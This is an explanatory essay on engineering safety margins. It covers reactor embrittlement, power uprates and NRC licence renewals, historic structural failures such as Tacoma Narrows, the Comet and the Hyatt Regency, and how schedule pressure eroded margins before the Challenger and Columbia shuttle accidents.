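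Owners have often asked the NRC for permission to leave a capsule in longer. This is reasonable, because a capsule removed early can't show what the steel will be like after 80 years. But the owner gets no new measurements while the capsule stays in. In 2023 a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the NRC to shut down Unit 1 at Diablo Canyon in California, partly because its owner had last tested a capsule in 2003. The NRC did not order a shutdown. Its staff had warned the year before that the usual formula could underestimate embrittlement at high exposures, and that postponed tests were leaving too few samples in that range.

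Delaying one capsule is reasonable if the owner has recently tested another. A gap of 20 years is much harder to justify, particularly when the owner is relying on the formula where it is least certain.

Agreeing on a better formula has also been slow. In 2019 the reactor developer NuScale petitioned NRC to allow a newer formula from the standards body ASTM as an alternative. NRC's *Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement for Steel Reactor Vessels* (2025) announced that the agency had rejected the petition. Marzano (2025), in *Commissioner Marzano Vote Comments for SECY-21-0088*, supported the rejection but thanked NuScale for drawing attention to the difficulty of calculating embrittlement.

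### More power from the same reactor

Owners can also run a reactor harder. An increase in its licensed power is called an uprate, and NRC says that US commercial reactors have excess capacity by design to allow for one. NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* describes three kinds, and the trade publisher Industrial Info Resources puts the largest at as much as 20%:

| Kind of uprate | Usual size | What the owner does |
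|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | Measures the reactor's power more precisely |
| Stretch | Up to 7% | Uses spare capacity in the existing design, often by changing instrument settings |
| Extended | Up to 20% | Replaces major equipment, such as turbines and pumps |

Plant owners have already used much of the capacity that was easiest to obtain. NRC's *Regulations and Guidance for Power Uprates* states that the agency has approved many of the available stretch uprates and expects only a limited number of further applications.

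A measurement uprate produces more power without any change to the reactor. Operators calculate the reactor's power from how much water flows into the reactor or its steam generators and how much heat that water picks up. Appendix K's extra 2% allows for errors in this measurement, so engineers would analyse accidents at 3,060 megawatts (MW) for a reactor licensed to produce 3,000 MW of heat.

Now suppose the owner installs an ultrasonic flow meter that reduces the possible error in the measured power to 0.4%. The reactor can then run at 3,048 MW, because an error of 0.4% would take it to about 3,060 MW, which the old accident analysis covers. The owner gains 48 MW of heat, or roughly 16 MW of electricity.

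The highest power that the reactor might accidentally reach has not changed, but its usual power is now closer to it. If the old meter was accurate, the reactor ran at 3,000 MW with 60 MW to spare, and after the uprate it has only 12 MW to spare. The owner has used better measurement to produce more electricity, so the margin that covered the old meter's uncertainty is no longer available to cover anything else.

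This is a fair trade if the 2% only had to cover measurement error, but nobody can be sure of that without a documented basis for the number. The trade also makes safety depend more on the new meter. In 2003 the energy company Exelon found that ultrasonic meters at its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois had been reading low, so the reactors had at times run slightly above their licensed power.

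An uprate can also use up time that a renewal depends on. A 2% uprate would make little difference to the imaginary weld. If a 20% uprate began in year 40 and proportionally raised the number of neutrons reaching the wall, the weld would reach 270 °F after about 83 years instead of 91. It would still qualify for 80 years, but with about 1.6 °F to spare instead of 6 °F. An owner who plans both changes should therefore assess them together.

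### The steam dryers at Quad Cities

In December 2001 the NRC approved an extended uprate of almost 18% for the two boiling-water reactors at Quad Cities in Illinois. Unit 2 began running at the higher power in March 2002. Within about three months its steam was carrying too much moisture, and workers who opened the reactor found that a plate had broken off the steam dryer.

A steam dryer is a large metal structure at the top of the vessel that removes water droplets from the steam before it goes to the turbine. It has no safety function of its own, but loose pieces can damage equipment or stop a valve from closing. Exelon repaired the dryer, and it cracked again in 2003. The dryer in Unit 1 failed that year too. Exelon reduced power for long periods and installed stronger dryers in 2005.

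Engineers eventually traced the cracking to sound. At higher power, steam flowed faster past the openings of short pipes leading to the relief valves and made the pipes resonate, as a bottle does when someone blows across its neck. The pressure waves travelled back up the steam lines and shook the dryer until it cracked from fatigue.

Ordinary load scaling would not have predicted this. The force of flowing steam is roughly proportional to the square of its speed, so 18% more speed should produce about 39% more force, which the old dryers might have survived. But a resonance can be almost absent at one speed and severe at a slightly higher one, and engineers had learned very little about it from nearly 30 years of operation at the original power. Much of the case for an uprate depends on the plant's service record, which covers only the conditions in which the plant has run.

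### Faster reviews and longer renewals

Demand for electricity has given reactor owners a strong reason to seek longer operating lives and higher power. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) reports a 20-year contract for Google to buy power from Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, to support uprates at 11 reactors. Three weeks later, the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion to help finance 1.1 gigawatts of uprates at eight plants, probably including some of the same projects (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*).

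Licence renewals that let reactors run for 80 years are becoming routine. In April 2026 the NRC approved one for the Robinson plant in South Carolina, about a year after the owner applied. In June it renewed the licences of the two Hatch reactors in Georgia to 2054 and 2058, according to T&D World's *NRC Approves 20-Year License Renewal for Georgia's Hatch Nuclear Plant*. The oldest operating US reactor, Nine Mile Point Unit 1 in New York, came online in 1969. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that Constellation applied for the reactor's second renewal in March 2026.

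President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reconsider how long renewals should last, as part of a complete revision of its regulations. The agency's July 2026 proposal would double the maximum renewal from 20 years to 40. A reactor now licensed for 60 years could get permission to run for 100, and one licensed for 80 could get 120. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) quoted an NRC official who said the agency still meant to finish its reviews in a year if applications were good.

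The case for the change rests mainly on experience. Most US reactors have already run for more than 40 years, many for more than 50, and the NRC says its inspections confirm that owners are finding and fixing ageing problems in time. It has found no fundamental gap in the understanding of ageing that owners could not deal with through existing processes. Repeating a full review every 20 years also takes time that specialists could spend on deteriorating equipment.

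However, the NRC originally chose 20 years because a renewal gave it "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what it knew about ageing. The agency now has much more experience of reactors between 40 and 60 years old, but none of a commercial reactor at 90. Its main technical guidance on ageing goes only to 80 years, so an applicant who wanted to go further would have to consider what the guidance was missing. The same proposal warns that new kinds of damage may emerge in passive parts, known kinds may progress faster than expected, and safety margins may shrink.

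The NRC also wants to let owners apply for renewal much earlier. They currently have to wait until their licence has no more than 20 years left, a rule meant to ensure that a plant had enough operating history to reveal ageing problems. Under the proposal, an owner could apply at any point in the current term, so the NRC might approve a ten-year-old reactor to operate until year 80. The agency argues that experience from similar plants can substitute for a plant's own history, and it has already exempted several plants from the present limit. The proposal would also require the owner to keep the renewed licence up to date until it took effect.

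Opponents thought even 20 years was too early. In a petition that the NRC summarised in 2012, they argued that owners can't accurately predict failures that far ahead because equipment doesn't fail at a steady rate. They have a point, but an old prediction does little harm if the owner keeps checking it. For the vessel, 10 CFR 50.61 requires a new assessment whenever the projected reference temperature changes significantly. Parts without their own numerical limit depend more on the renewal review and routine inspections.

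Another proposal would let owners use risk estimates to decide which passive parts need an ageing review. The NRC rejected this approach in 1995 because it doubted the quality of the data and models. It now thinks both are good enough, but owners would not be able to exclude a part from review merely because it had been reliable so far.

Some critics worry more about the NRC's staffing. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency has been losing people faster than usual and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were the most senior and experienced, and senators asked whether faster reviews would mean "skipped steps". In response to similar concerns about a rule on reusing government test data, the NRC said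 it would still review every application independently.

The time between reviews is probably a bigger problem than their speed. A competent team may well be able to review a good application in a year, and the NRC has now done so several times. If the reviewers miss something, the mistake will last until the next review unless an inspector or the owner finds it first. The proposal could double the time between reviews.

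### Records, measurements and the power to refuse

Engineers can renew a calculation only if they know what the original one assumed. Gaps in the records also require a larger margin. If nobody had measured the starting temperature of the imaginary weld, its owner would have to use a typical value. With a typical value of the same 0 °F and a standard deviation of 17 °F, the margin would rise from 56 °F to about 66 °F. The same steel would then reach its limit after about 74 years and no longer qualify for a second renewal.

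The ageing also has to be measurable before it becomes dangerous. Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, was supposed to be one of the first to renew its licence. Its owner had stopped testing vessel samples in the 1960s and did not know the exact composition of some of the welds. When NRC staff questioned whether the vessel was still safe, the owner could not show that it was without expensive new work, and it closed the plant permanently in 1992.

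An expiry date protects people only if the regulator can refuse to extend it. In February 2022 the NRC's commissioners stopped issuing renewals that extended reactor licences to 80 years, after the agency had granted some. POWER's *NRC Dramatically Reconsiders SLR Approvals, Sets New Conditions for Nuclear Life Extensions* explains that the staff had relied on a general environmental study that covered only a plant's first renewal. The problem concerned the environmental review, not the strength of any reactor vessel, but it held up plans for at least 20 reactors.

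Environmental groups had raised that problem in legal challenges, and an NRC licensing board had initially ruled against them. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a rule published in November 2026 still allows such challenges but generally puts those against renewals on a 12-month schedule and those against measurement and stretch uprates on a faster one. The NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, which should help small local groups, but they will still have less time to find a mistake in an application that may cover the next 40 years.

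## Failure modes that safety factors did not cover

A structure can be strong against one kind of failure and weak against another. A rope that can hold ten climbers, for example, can still snap if it rubs over a sharp edge. The steam dryers at Quad Cities cracked because of a resonance that nobody had calculated.

### Tacoma Narrows: a steady push and a growing twist

When the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in 1940, it had the third-longest suspended span in the world. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted a light, slender deck. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* reports that the bridge's length was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and that its deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot. According to The Engineer's *This week in 1941*, the bridge was also the first suspension bridge of its type to support the road with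 solid plate girders. Wind could blow through the open trusses of earlier bridges, but it had to go over or under these girders.

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved from the start. Cheruku (2018) cites observations of 48-inch oscillations in winds of only 3 to 4 mph. Four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 42 mph twisted the deck until it fell into the water. The federal board that investigated the collapse found that the bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered" in similar designs (quoted in Griggs, 2022).

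The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so a bridge designed for a steady 84 mph wind would have a safety factor of 4 against a steady 42 mph wind. But the Tacoma deck's own motion changed the forces on it, an effect engineers call flutter. As the deck twisted, it met the wind at a different angle, and the altered air forces pushed it further on the next twist.

Irvine (2009) reports that the bridge's deck twisted once every five seconds but should have shed eddies about once a second. These rates don't fit the common explanation that the collapse was simple resonance, in which gusts or eddies happened to push in time with the bridge.

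Extra strength does little to protect a bridge deck from flutter. Suppose each twist takes five seconds and is 8% larger than the one before. The movement then doubles about every 45 seconds, so a deck twice as strong, with the same shape, weight and stiffness, would last about 45 seconds longer.

The remedy was to change how the deck responds to wind. The blog The Weaker Party (2024) lists wind-tunnel testing a model of every suspension bridge design among the board's main points. The replacement bridge at Tacoma had stiffening trusses.

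### The Comet: one high pressure and thousands of ordinary ones

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of its time. Its cabin had to hold 8.25 pounds per square inch more than the air outside, a difference about 50% greater than usual. British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure without permanent deformation and up to twice its working pressure without breaking. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2½ times its working pressure and tested two large sections at twice.

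The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains that de Havilland expected this high factor to cover fatigue as well. The company believed that a cabin undamaged by twice its working pressure would not crack from thousands of flights at normal pressure, and the airworthiness authority and other experts agreed. In 1953, when engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in cabins, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised the front test section until it failed at the corner of a window. It had lasted 18,000 cycles, more than the 10,000 or so flights the company wanted from each aircraft.

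On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Its cabin had passed a proof test at 1⅓ times working pressure two months earlier. The airline suspended its Comet services and made changes to cover what the head of the airworthiness authority called "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". De Havilland still trusted its fatigue test, in which a cabin section had lasted 18,000 pressure cycles, so nobody strengthened the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and 16 days later another Comet crashed near Naples.

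Government engineers then put a whole Comet in a water tank and pumped its cabin pressure up and down to imitate flights:

| Cabin | Pressurisations before it failed |
|---|---|
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 900 |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Aircraft in the water tank | 3,060, including 1,230 real flights |
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 |

The court heard that the lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of at least 9 at such high stresses, so the first three results were compatible. But the test section had lasted 20 times as long as the Naples aircraft.

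Part of the explanation is that de Havilland had already tested that section at twice the working pressure. The company had calculated an average stress of 28,000 psi over two or three inches near the window corners. Twice that is 56,000 psi, below the 65,000 psi at which the metal would break. But at the edge of the window, the stress in flight was probably about 43,000 psi. Doubling the pressure would have raised it to 86,000 psi if the metal had stayed elastic. Instead, the metal at the edge stretched slightly and the skin around it took up the load, so the section survived.

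After the overload, the stretched metal in the test section carried less stress at normal pressure than it would have in a new aircraft, so the section had a longer fatigue life than the aircraft it represented. The court called this "at any rate a partial explanation", because the section was also incomplete and had a stiff bulkhead near the windows. High loads also slowed cracking in the first KC-135 fatigue test.

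The court did not blame de Havilland, which had followed the good practice of the time. It thought future designs would probably need two complete test cabins, one for static loads and one for repeated loads. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* quotes a 1956 British rule that required a repeated loading test on a complete cabin that had "not been used previously for strength test work".

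### The Hyatt Regency: a small change that doubled a load

The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City had two walkways in its atrium, one above the other, hanging from the roof on steel rods. In the original design, each rod ran from the roof through a beam of the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one, so the nut under the upper beam had to support only the upper walkway. Early in 1979, the design changed to use two shorter rods in place of each long one, the first running from the roof to the upper beam and the second from the upper beam to the lower walkway. The roof still carried the same total weight, but the connection at the upper beam now had to support both walkways.

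On 17 July 1981 the walkways fell onto a crowd, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*. The National Bureau of Standards (1982) calculated that even the original arrangement would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. Doubling the load halved that to about 30%. This is close to the load at the moment of collapse, which a supplement (National Bureau of Standards, 1982) estimated at 31% of what a connection designed to the code should have held.

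The structure therefore lacked the safety factor that the code required. A stronger rod or a thicker floor would not have helped, because the beam connection would still have failed. BTW Media points to incomplete design information and unclear delegation, and rejects the idea that a fabricator's change spoiled an otherwise compliant design. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers in charge.

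### Ronan Point: walls without support

On 16 May 1968, gas exploded in an 18th-floor flat in Ronan Point, a two-month-old tower block in east London. The builders had assembled the block from large concrete panels, and each outer wall helped support the flats above. According to a government summary in Hansard (1984), the explosion blew out part of a load-bearing wall, and the south-east corner of the block collapsed. London Museum's *Built to fail* calls the blast relatively minor and says that five people died, though other accounts say four.

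A wall panel can have a large safety factor for the weight above it and still give way when pushed sideways. The strength of the panels above then makes little difference, because nothing is holding them up. Building's *What went wrong and why* reports the inquiry's finding that most engineers working on such blocks had not considered progressive collapse, in which one local failure brings down part after part. According to a report of the hearings in Building (1968), they had no code of practice for industrialised buildings to remind them of the risk.

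In 1970 the government changed the building regulations for blocks of five or more storeys. Engineers had to show that the loss of one structural part would cause only limited damage, or make that part strong enough to withstand a specified blast pressure. Older blocks remained a problem. Inside Housing's *Gas explosion at Ledbury blocks could cause disproportionate collapse* reports that, decades later, the engineering firm Arup found the walls and ties of the Ledbury blocks in London were not robust enough for piped gas.

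### How many failures come from human error?

According to NASA's engineers, the aircraft safety factor does not cover faulty analysis or poor design, but such mistakes are common among structures that fail. *Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures* scored 23 major accidents against a list of possible contributing causes and found that human error was the main one. The engineer Joachim Scheer, who compiled a book of bridge failures, found "hardly any case" that more detailed calculation could have prevented, as quoted in The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010). He thought the engineers had either never considered some possibility or been grossly rash.

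Any percentage depends heavily on the definition of error. If error means a departure from accepted practice, the Hyatt connection clearly counts, but Tacoma Narrows and the Comet do not. If error includes failing to think of something, all four cases count.

The high share of failures caused by human error is also partly a sign that safety factors work. If one building a year fails in a country because of unlucky loads or weak material, and nine fail because of mistakes, then mistakes cause 90% of its failures. If the country relaxed its safety factors and the first kind of failure rose to nine a year, mistakes would cause only 50%, although nobody had become more careful. The surveys also leave out mistakes in buildings that are still standing, and safety factors may have covered some of those mistakes. Melchers (1995) stresses in *Human Errors and Structural Reliability* that significant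 structural failures are very rare.

The surveys suggest that raising safety factors further would prevent only some of the failures that still happen, but they don't show that engineers could safely reduce those factors.

### Does success lead to failure?

Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued in 1977 that some major bridge failures followed a pattern. Engineers develop a new type of bridge cautiously, and it works. Their successors make it longer or lighter and forget why the early designs had certain features. Eventually an effect that was too small to matter in the first bridges becomes large enough to destroy one. Sibly and Walker called this "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour".

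Suspension bridges fit the argument well. Brady recounts that John Roebling, designer of the Brooklyn Bridge, knew by the 1850s that wind could destroy a flexible deck, so he used stiffening trusses and extra cables. These measures worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about the danger and gradually left them out.

The engineer Henry Petroski took up the argument in American Scientist (2004) and discussed the claim that such failures occur roughly every 30 years. The failures are those of the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and several box-girder bridges (about 1970). Sibly and Walker suggested that 30 years might be long enough for a communication gap to open between generations of engineers, but they offered the interval as "a point for discussion" and accepted that it might be a coincidence.

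The even spacing of major bridge failures is probably a coincidence. The pattern came from a study of 143 accidents, which left plenty of room to find a handful at regular intervals. In the 1990s Petroski expected the next failure around 2000 and thought cable-stayed bridges the likeliest type, but none collapsed. He then counted two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed under pedestrians and had to close but did not fall. Accepting a different type of bridge and a milder failure makes his prediction a weak test of the pattern. Brady notes that Petroski excluded the Minneapolis bridge that did collapse in 2007, because the cause was undersized steel plates and not a new type of behaviour.

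The evidence for the mechanism is better because it doesn't depend on the dates. The two footbridges are a good example. People push slightly from side to side as they walk, and designers had been able to ignore this on shorter, stiffer bridges. On these two, the frequency of the pushes was close to the bridge's natural frequency. When the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more.

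Even so, the historical cases were chosen because they ended badly. Nobody has counted how many designs engineers extended without trouble, so we can't infer from the pattern how risky an extension is. The Tay Bridge is also a doubtful example. Petroski himself says none of its spans exceeded contemporary experience, and the president of the inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained.

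Brosnan (2008) makes a different objection, that engineers use Petroski's work to tell the public that failures come with progress, while condemning "bad" engineers in their own literature. He thinks this confuses honest mistakes with misconduct. An ordinary slip like the one at the Hyatt can be explained without a theory of progress.

### What engineers do besides adding strength

*Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* explains why errors are hard to include in a building code. In *Human Error Analysis*, Górski and Skowronek describe controlling errors by making them less frequent or by making their consequences less serious.

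Alternative load paths limit the consequences of a failure by letting other parts carry a broken part's load, but only if engineers have allowed for it. Suppose four cables share a weight equally, each with a safety factor of 1.5. If one slowly gives way, the other three each carry a third more, and they hold. If it snaps, the weight drops and bounces, which can briefly double the extra load. Each remaining cable then carries 1.67 times its original load, and all three break. Spare parts also help little if they share a defect, as the connections at the Hyatt did.

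Ductile materials stretch or bend before they break, so people may notice a sagging beam in time to leave, while brittle ones such as cast iron and glass give much less warning. But even ductile materials give little warning of fatigue failure. In the Comet, ductility also allowed the test section to survive a pressure that should have exposed the high stress at the windows.

An independent checker can catch slips. At the Hyatt, comparing the old and new rod arrangements would probably have been enough to catch the error. Checking works less well when the checker and the designer have learned the same theory. The airworthiness authority's review of the Comet gave little protection against the company's mistake about fatigue because the authority had made the same mistake.

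Prototype tests can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted, but only if they include whatever causes it. The Passerelle Solferino passed a test in which 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to make it vibrate, but it swayed on the day it opened.

Near misses are often the least harmful way to discover a failure mode. Several suspension bridges had moved in the wind before Tacoma Narrows, and crowds had made road bridges in Auckland and San Francisco sway long before the Millennium Bridge opened. Footbridge designers generally treated the Auckland and San Francisco cases as anomalies. Confidential reporting schemes, such as CROSS in Britain, let engineers tell others about problems that did not end in disaster. These reports help only if somebody is willing to change a design that has so far survived. NASA failed to change the booster seals before it lost the space shuttle Challenger.

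### Which failure does the factor cover?

Engineers should list the failures they have checked a factor of safety against. When a design is much longer, lighter or more heavily used than its predecessors, they should return to that list and ask which effects that used to be too small to matter might now matter. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had twice the length-to-width ratio of an earlier bridge, which was a reason to ask this question even though the static wind calculation was sound.

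A safety factor gives dependable protection only against failure modes that someone has analysed. Extra strength may also help against a danger nobody has thought of, but engineers can't know how much, so they can't count that help as part of their margin.

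## How schedule pressure eroded margins before Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and seven people died in each accident. Unlike the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, who had not thought of flutter, NASA had seen the fault behind each accident on many earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, and both times managers wanted to keep to a launch schedule.

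### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters from stacked steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, and a layer of putty protected the rings from burning gas. At ignition, pressure would push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported that neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings.

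In 1977 Thiokol used water to pressurise a booster case to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case passed this strength test, but its joint bent open by up to 0.052 inches, which loosened the O-rings that sealed it. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, wanted a redesign, and in 1979 they called Thiokol's defence of the joint "completely unacceptable".

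By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second O-ring might not seal once the motor reached 40% of its maximum expected pressure. NASA's rules required a backup seal, so the agency waived that requirement for the joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

### From no erosion to acceptable erosion

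The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with an O-ring eroded by 0.053 inches. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA approved further flights based on this margin of less than 6%.

NASA's leak test made the erosion more likely. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, and the air could blow holes in the putty that later let hot gas reach the rings. NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch so that the putty could not mask a leak in a ring. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in the joints between the cases, compared with six of the next 15 in the Commission's table.

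On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53 °F, the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past the first ring in four joints, two of them between case segments, and for the first time heat affected a second ring. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said the grease between the rings was black like coal. Thiokol told NASA that cold made such leaks more likely, yet described the condition as "not desirable" but "acceptable".

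Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100 °F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In flight, the second ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 0.17 seconds.

In April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the maximum calculated on the assumption that it would seal. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded by imposing a "launch constraint", which required managers to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The officials above him who approved launches did not know the constraint existed.

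### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was 26 °F. In a telephone conference the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53 °F or warmer. According to testimony to the Commission, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch limit on the eve of a launch and that the shuttle might not fly until April as a result. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

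The engineers' evidence had a weakness, because hot gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75 °F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* adds that Thiokol had used the same data to support earlier launches.

Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour to confer. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then reversed the recommendation. They argued that the first ring could tolerate three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not.

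Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove it, because the shuttle had never flown in such cold. The O-rings were at about 31 °F the next morning. A joint in the right booster failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

### A "safety factor of three"

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Richard Feynman attacked officials' reasoning about O-ring erosion. On the cold flight of January 1985, erosion had reached one-third of an O-ring's radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the joint to a new bridge whose beam cracks one-third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has not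 fallen, but it has no safety factor, because its beams were not supposed to crack.

Officials could get very different ratios by choosing different comparisons:

| Erosion seen or predicted | Damage a ring tolerated in a test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.090 inches, calculated maximum | 0.095 inches | 1.06 |
| 0.053 inches, worst seen between cases | 0.125 inches | 2.4 |
| One-third of the radius, January 1985 | One radius | 3 |

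For the nozzle ring that lost 0.171 inches, the ratio would have been about 0.7.

A factor of safety starts from the expected load, and designers expected no O-ring erosion. Officials instead used the erosion they had already seen as their baseline, which was reasonable only if they could predict the worst case. Air Force engineers could fly an F-111 that might contain a small crack because they knew how cracks grow under a given load. But O-ring erosion depended on where holes formed in the putty, which nobody could predict. Thiokol's formula was a curve fitted to scattered data, and Feynman noted that some measurements were twice as high as the curve, so a predicted erosion of 0.090 inches could be 0.180 inches with an error that large.

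The ratio also measured erosion, which was the wrong failure. Gas could leak past a ring that had hardly eroded if the rubber was too cold and stiff to follow the moving metal, and thicker rubber would not necessarily have prevented that.

Feynman found a similar decline in standards for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Then cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Keeping a factor of 2 would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. It also redefined failure as a broken blade rather than a cracked one. In later tests, cracks appeared at 1,150 seconds. Feynman accepted that the blades might be safe, since cracks take time to grow, but thought NASA did not know enough about how fast they grew.

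### Foam becomes a maintenance problem

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and the specification allowed no debris from the critical part of it. The designers therefore required the shuttle's heat protection to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to accept much larger impacts. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 tiles. Over the whole programme, shuttles returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles.

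NASA engineers repaired the tiles and made some changes to the foam, but it kept coming off. By 1990 they were calling the foam loss a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long the shuttle needed between flights. They also began to call the damage "in family", NASA's term for a problem it had experienced, analysed and understood, although the agency still did not fully understand why the foam came off.

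Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near the struts that joined the shuttle to the tank. In October 2002 a piece about 12 inches long broke off and hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted managers to classify this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required an answer before the next flight. Managers instead asked the tank project to investigate, and the deadline for the investigation slipped until after the next two flights.

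The case for flying was that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the ramp's design had not changed, although it had. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not shed foam again. The office left out several earlier losses and assumed that the left and right ramps were equally likely to shed foam, when only the left one ever had. The Board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19%.

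NASA managers had a deadline for delivering Node 2, a part of the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the date artificial and described "intense schedule pressure". If the next flight had slipped beyond early December 2002, NASA would have missed the Node 2 date, and the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit. The Board thought the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision to fly.

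On 16 January 2003, foam from the left ramp hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers declined to obtain them or to have the crew inspect the damage. NASA had been more careful in 1988, when it asked the crew of Atlantis to inspect their shuttle the day after debris hit it. Atlantis had lost a tile, and only a thick aluminium plate underneath may have prevented a burn-through.

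The Board found that Columbia's engineers, like Thiokol's, had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They could hardly do this without pictures of the wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up.

### Four explanations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People notice a departure from what they expected, find a reason to accept it, and then judge the next departure against the new standard. In her account, most of the people involved followed the rules and believed they were acting safely. This fits the slow change in how NASA classified both O-ring erosion and foam. It describes the people who approved flights better than it describes some of those who worked on the joint. Marshall's engineers had objected to the joint since 1977, and in October 1985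 a Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!".

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken put more weight on success, arguing in a 1988 paper that organisations grow more confident with each success and trim their precautions until something breaks. The turbine blades are a good example, but the O-rings are a weaker one because the joint was faulty from the start and the first erosion appeared on the second flight, before NASA had much success to be confident about. As with Sibly and Walker's bridges, nobody has counted the cases that ended without failure.

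Others blame pressure from management. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, but he had an obvious reason to say so. A stronger objection is that pressure on one evening can't explain why NASA had accepted O-ring erosion for four years.

Edward Tufte, who writes about chart design, argued that a better display of the data could have prevented the Challenger launch. The evening before the launch, the managers compared only the flights with damage, which had launched at 53 to 75 °F and showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63 °F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. If the seven damaged flights had been scattered at random among the 24, the chance that they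 would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300.

The higher leak-test pressure alone does not explain the damage on the four cold flights, which all took place after NASA raised it. Among the 15 flights at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage, but only two of the 11 warmer ones did. Boisjoly and his co-authors later replied that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument and the data they had. Even a perfect chart would have had no data within 22 degrees of the launch temperature, but the engineers could have used it to answer the objection about the 75 °F flight.

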